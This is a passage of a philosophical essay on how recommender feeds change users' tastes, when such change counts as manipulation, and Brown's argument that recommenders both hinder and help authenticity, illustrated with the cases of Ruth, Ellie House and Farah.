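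But later preferences can't always determine what is right to recommend either, because then any successful manipulation would justify itself. Suppose a feed gradually leads someone to enjoy despising their neighbours. They may be more satisfied with it than they were with their old feed, and that satisfaction is part of the problem. Khosrowi and Beck's worry about recommenders that change the preferences meant to justify their recommendations would therefore remain even if platforms could measure preferences perfectly.

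Counting the preferences that people endorse on reflection is a natural compromise, but a feed may change the standards people use when they reflect. Ruth's love of jazz passes this test if she knows how she came by it and is glad. But someone whom recommendations have drawn into a fringe political movement may also endorse the change with complete conviction and pity the person they used to be, so the strength of their endorsement can't distinguish them from Ruth.

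Looking at how the change happened seems more promising. Ruth found more in the music by listening to it, and she can still enjoy other kinds and turn the app off. A change is more suspicious if it depended on false claims, on hiding alternatives, or on the person not realising that anyone was trying to change them. These tests aren't decisive, because a child who learns to like olives has rarely agreed to have their tastes changed, and we don't usually object. But the tests explain how two people can be equally happy with their new tastes when only one of them has reason to complain.

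Asking people beforehand has limits too, because the earlier Ruth can't easily judge what loving free jazz would be like. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher cited in *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), thinks people facing a life-changing decision can reasonably consider how it turned out for others like them. Someone unsure about having a child might ask how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood. A platform could likewise ask people who acquired a taste through its recommendations whether they are glad they did. It should include those who later gave it up, because those who kept it are the most likely to approve.

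### Finding oneself in a feed

Sometimes people can't tell whether a recommendation has changed their tastes or made them notice a taste they already had. Brown argues that recommenders can both hinder and help people in being their authentic selves.

Brown thinks authenticity has at least two parts. One is acting on desires one endorses on reflection, which he thinks current recommenders undermine by relying on clicks and viewing time. The other is understanding oneself, which a feed may help with. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic".

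Casey Doyle objects that people stop making up their own minds when they let an algorithm settle what they feel or want. The algorithm only generalises from other people, and it is up to each of us what we believe and intend. Brown replies that this applies to people who accept an algorithm's output without reflection. House used her recommendations to raise a question that only she could answer, as she might have used a remark from a friend.

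But a person can usually ask a friend to explain the remark, and usually can't find out why a feed showed them a post. Brown gives the invented example of Farah, a progressive Muslim raised in a conservative family. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must still be behaving like one. Annoyed, she spends more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives. But the system might have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she would have distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she didn't have.

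Farah's case resembles the traffic forecast because her reaction makes the apparent prediction less true. House's case could in principle resemble the jazz recommendations, if the recommendations in it had helped create the interest that seemed to confirm them. Brown doesn't think we have to choose strictly between discovering and creating ourselves. People form some desires only when somebody asks the right question, but they still need to know a good deal about themselves to form desires that suit them.

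Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices, including what "similar" means. "People like you watched this" would have been useless to Farah unless it specified whether those people shared her habits or her postcode. He also wants people to have more control over their feeds, but recognises that this could make it harder for them to understand themselves. If House had requested every playlist herself, she would probably never have seen the one that made her think. He suggests that a platform could tell people which group they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group likes.

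An honest explanation from Ruth's music app would be less flattering. It would be that the app chose jazz by coin toss, played her twenty tracks and recorded that she had come to like them. She would then have no reason to conclude that the app had detected that she already liked jazz, though she might reasonably keep listening.
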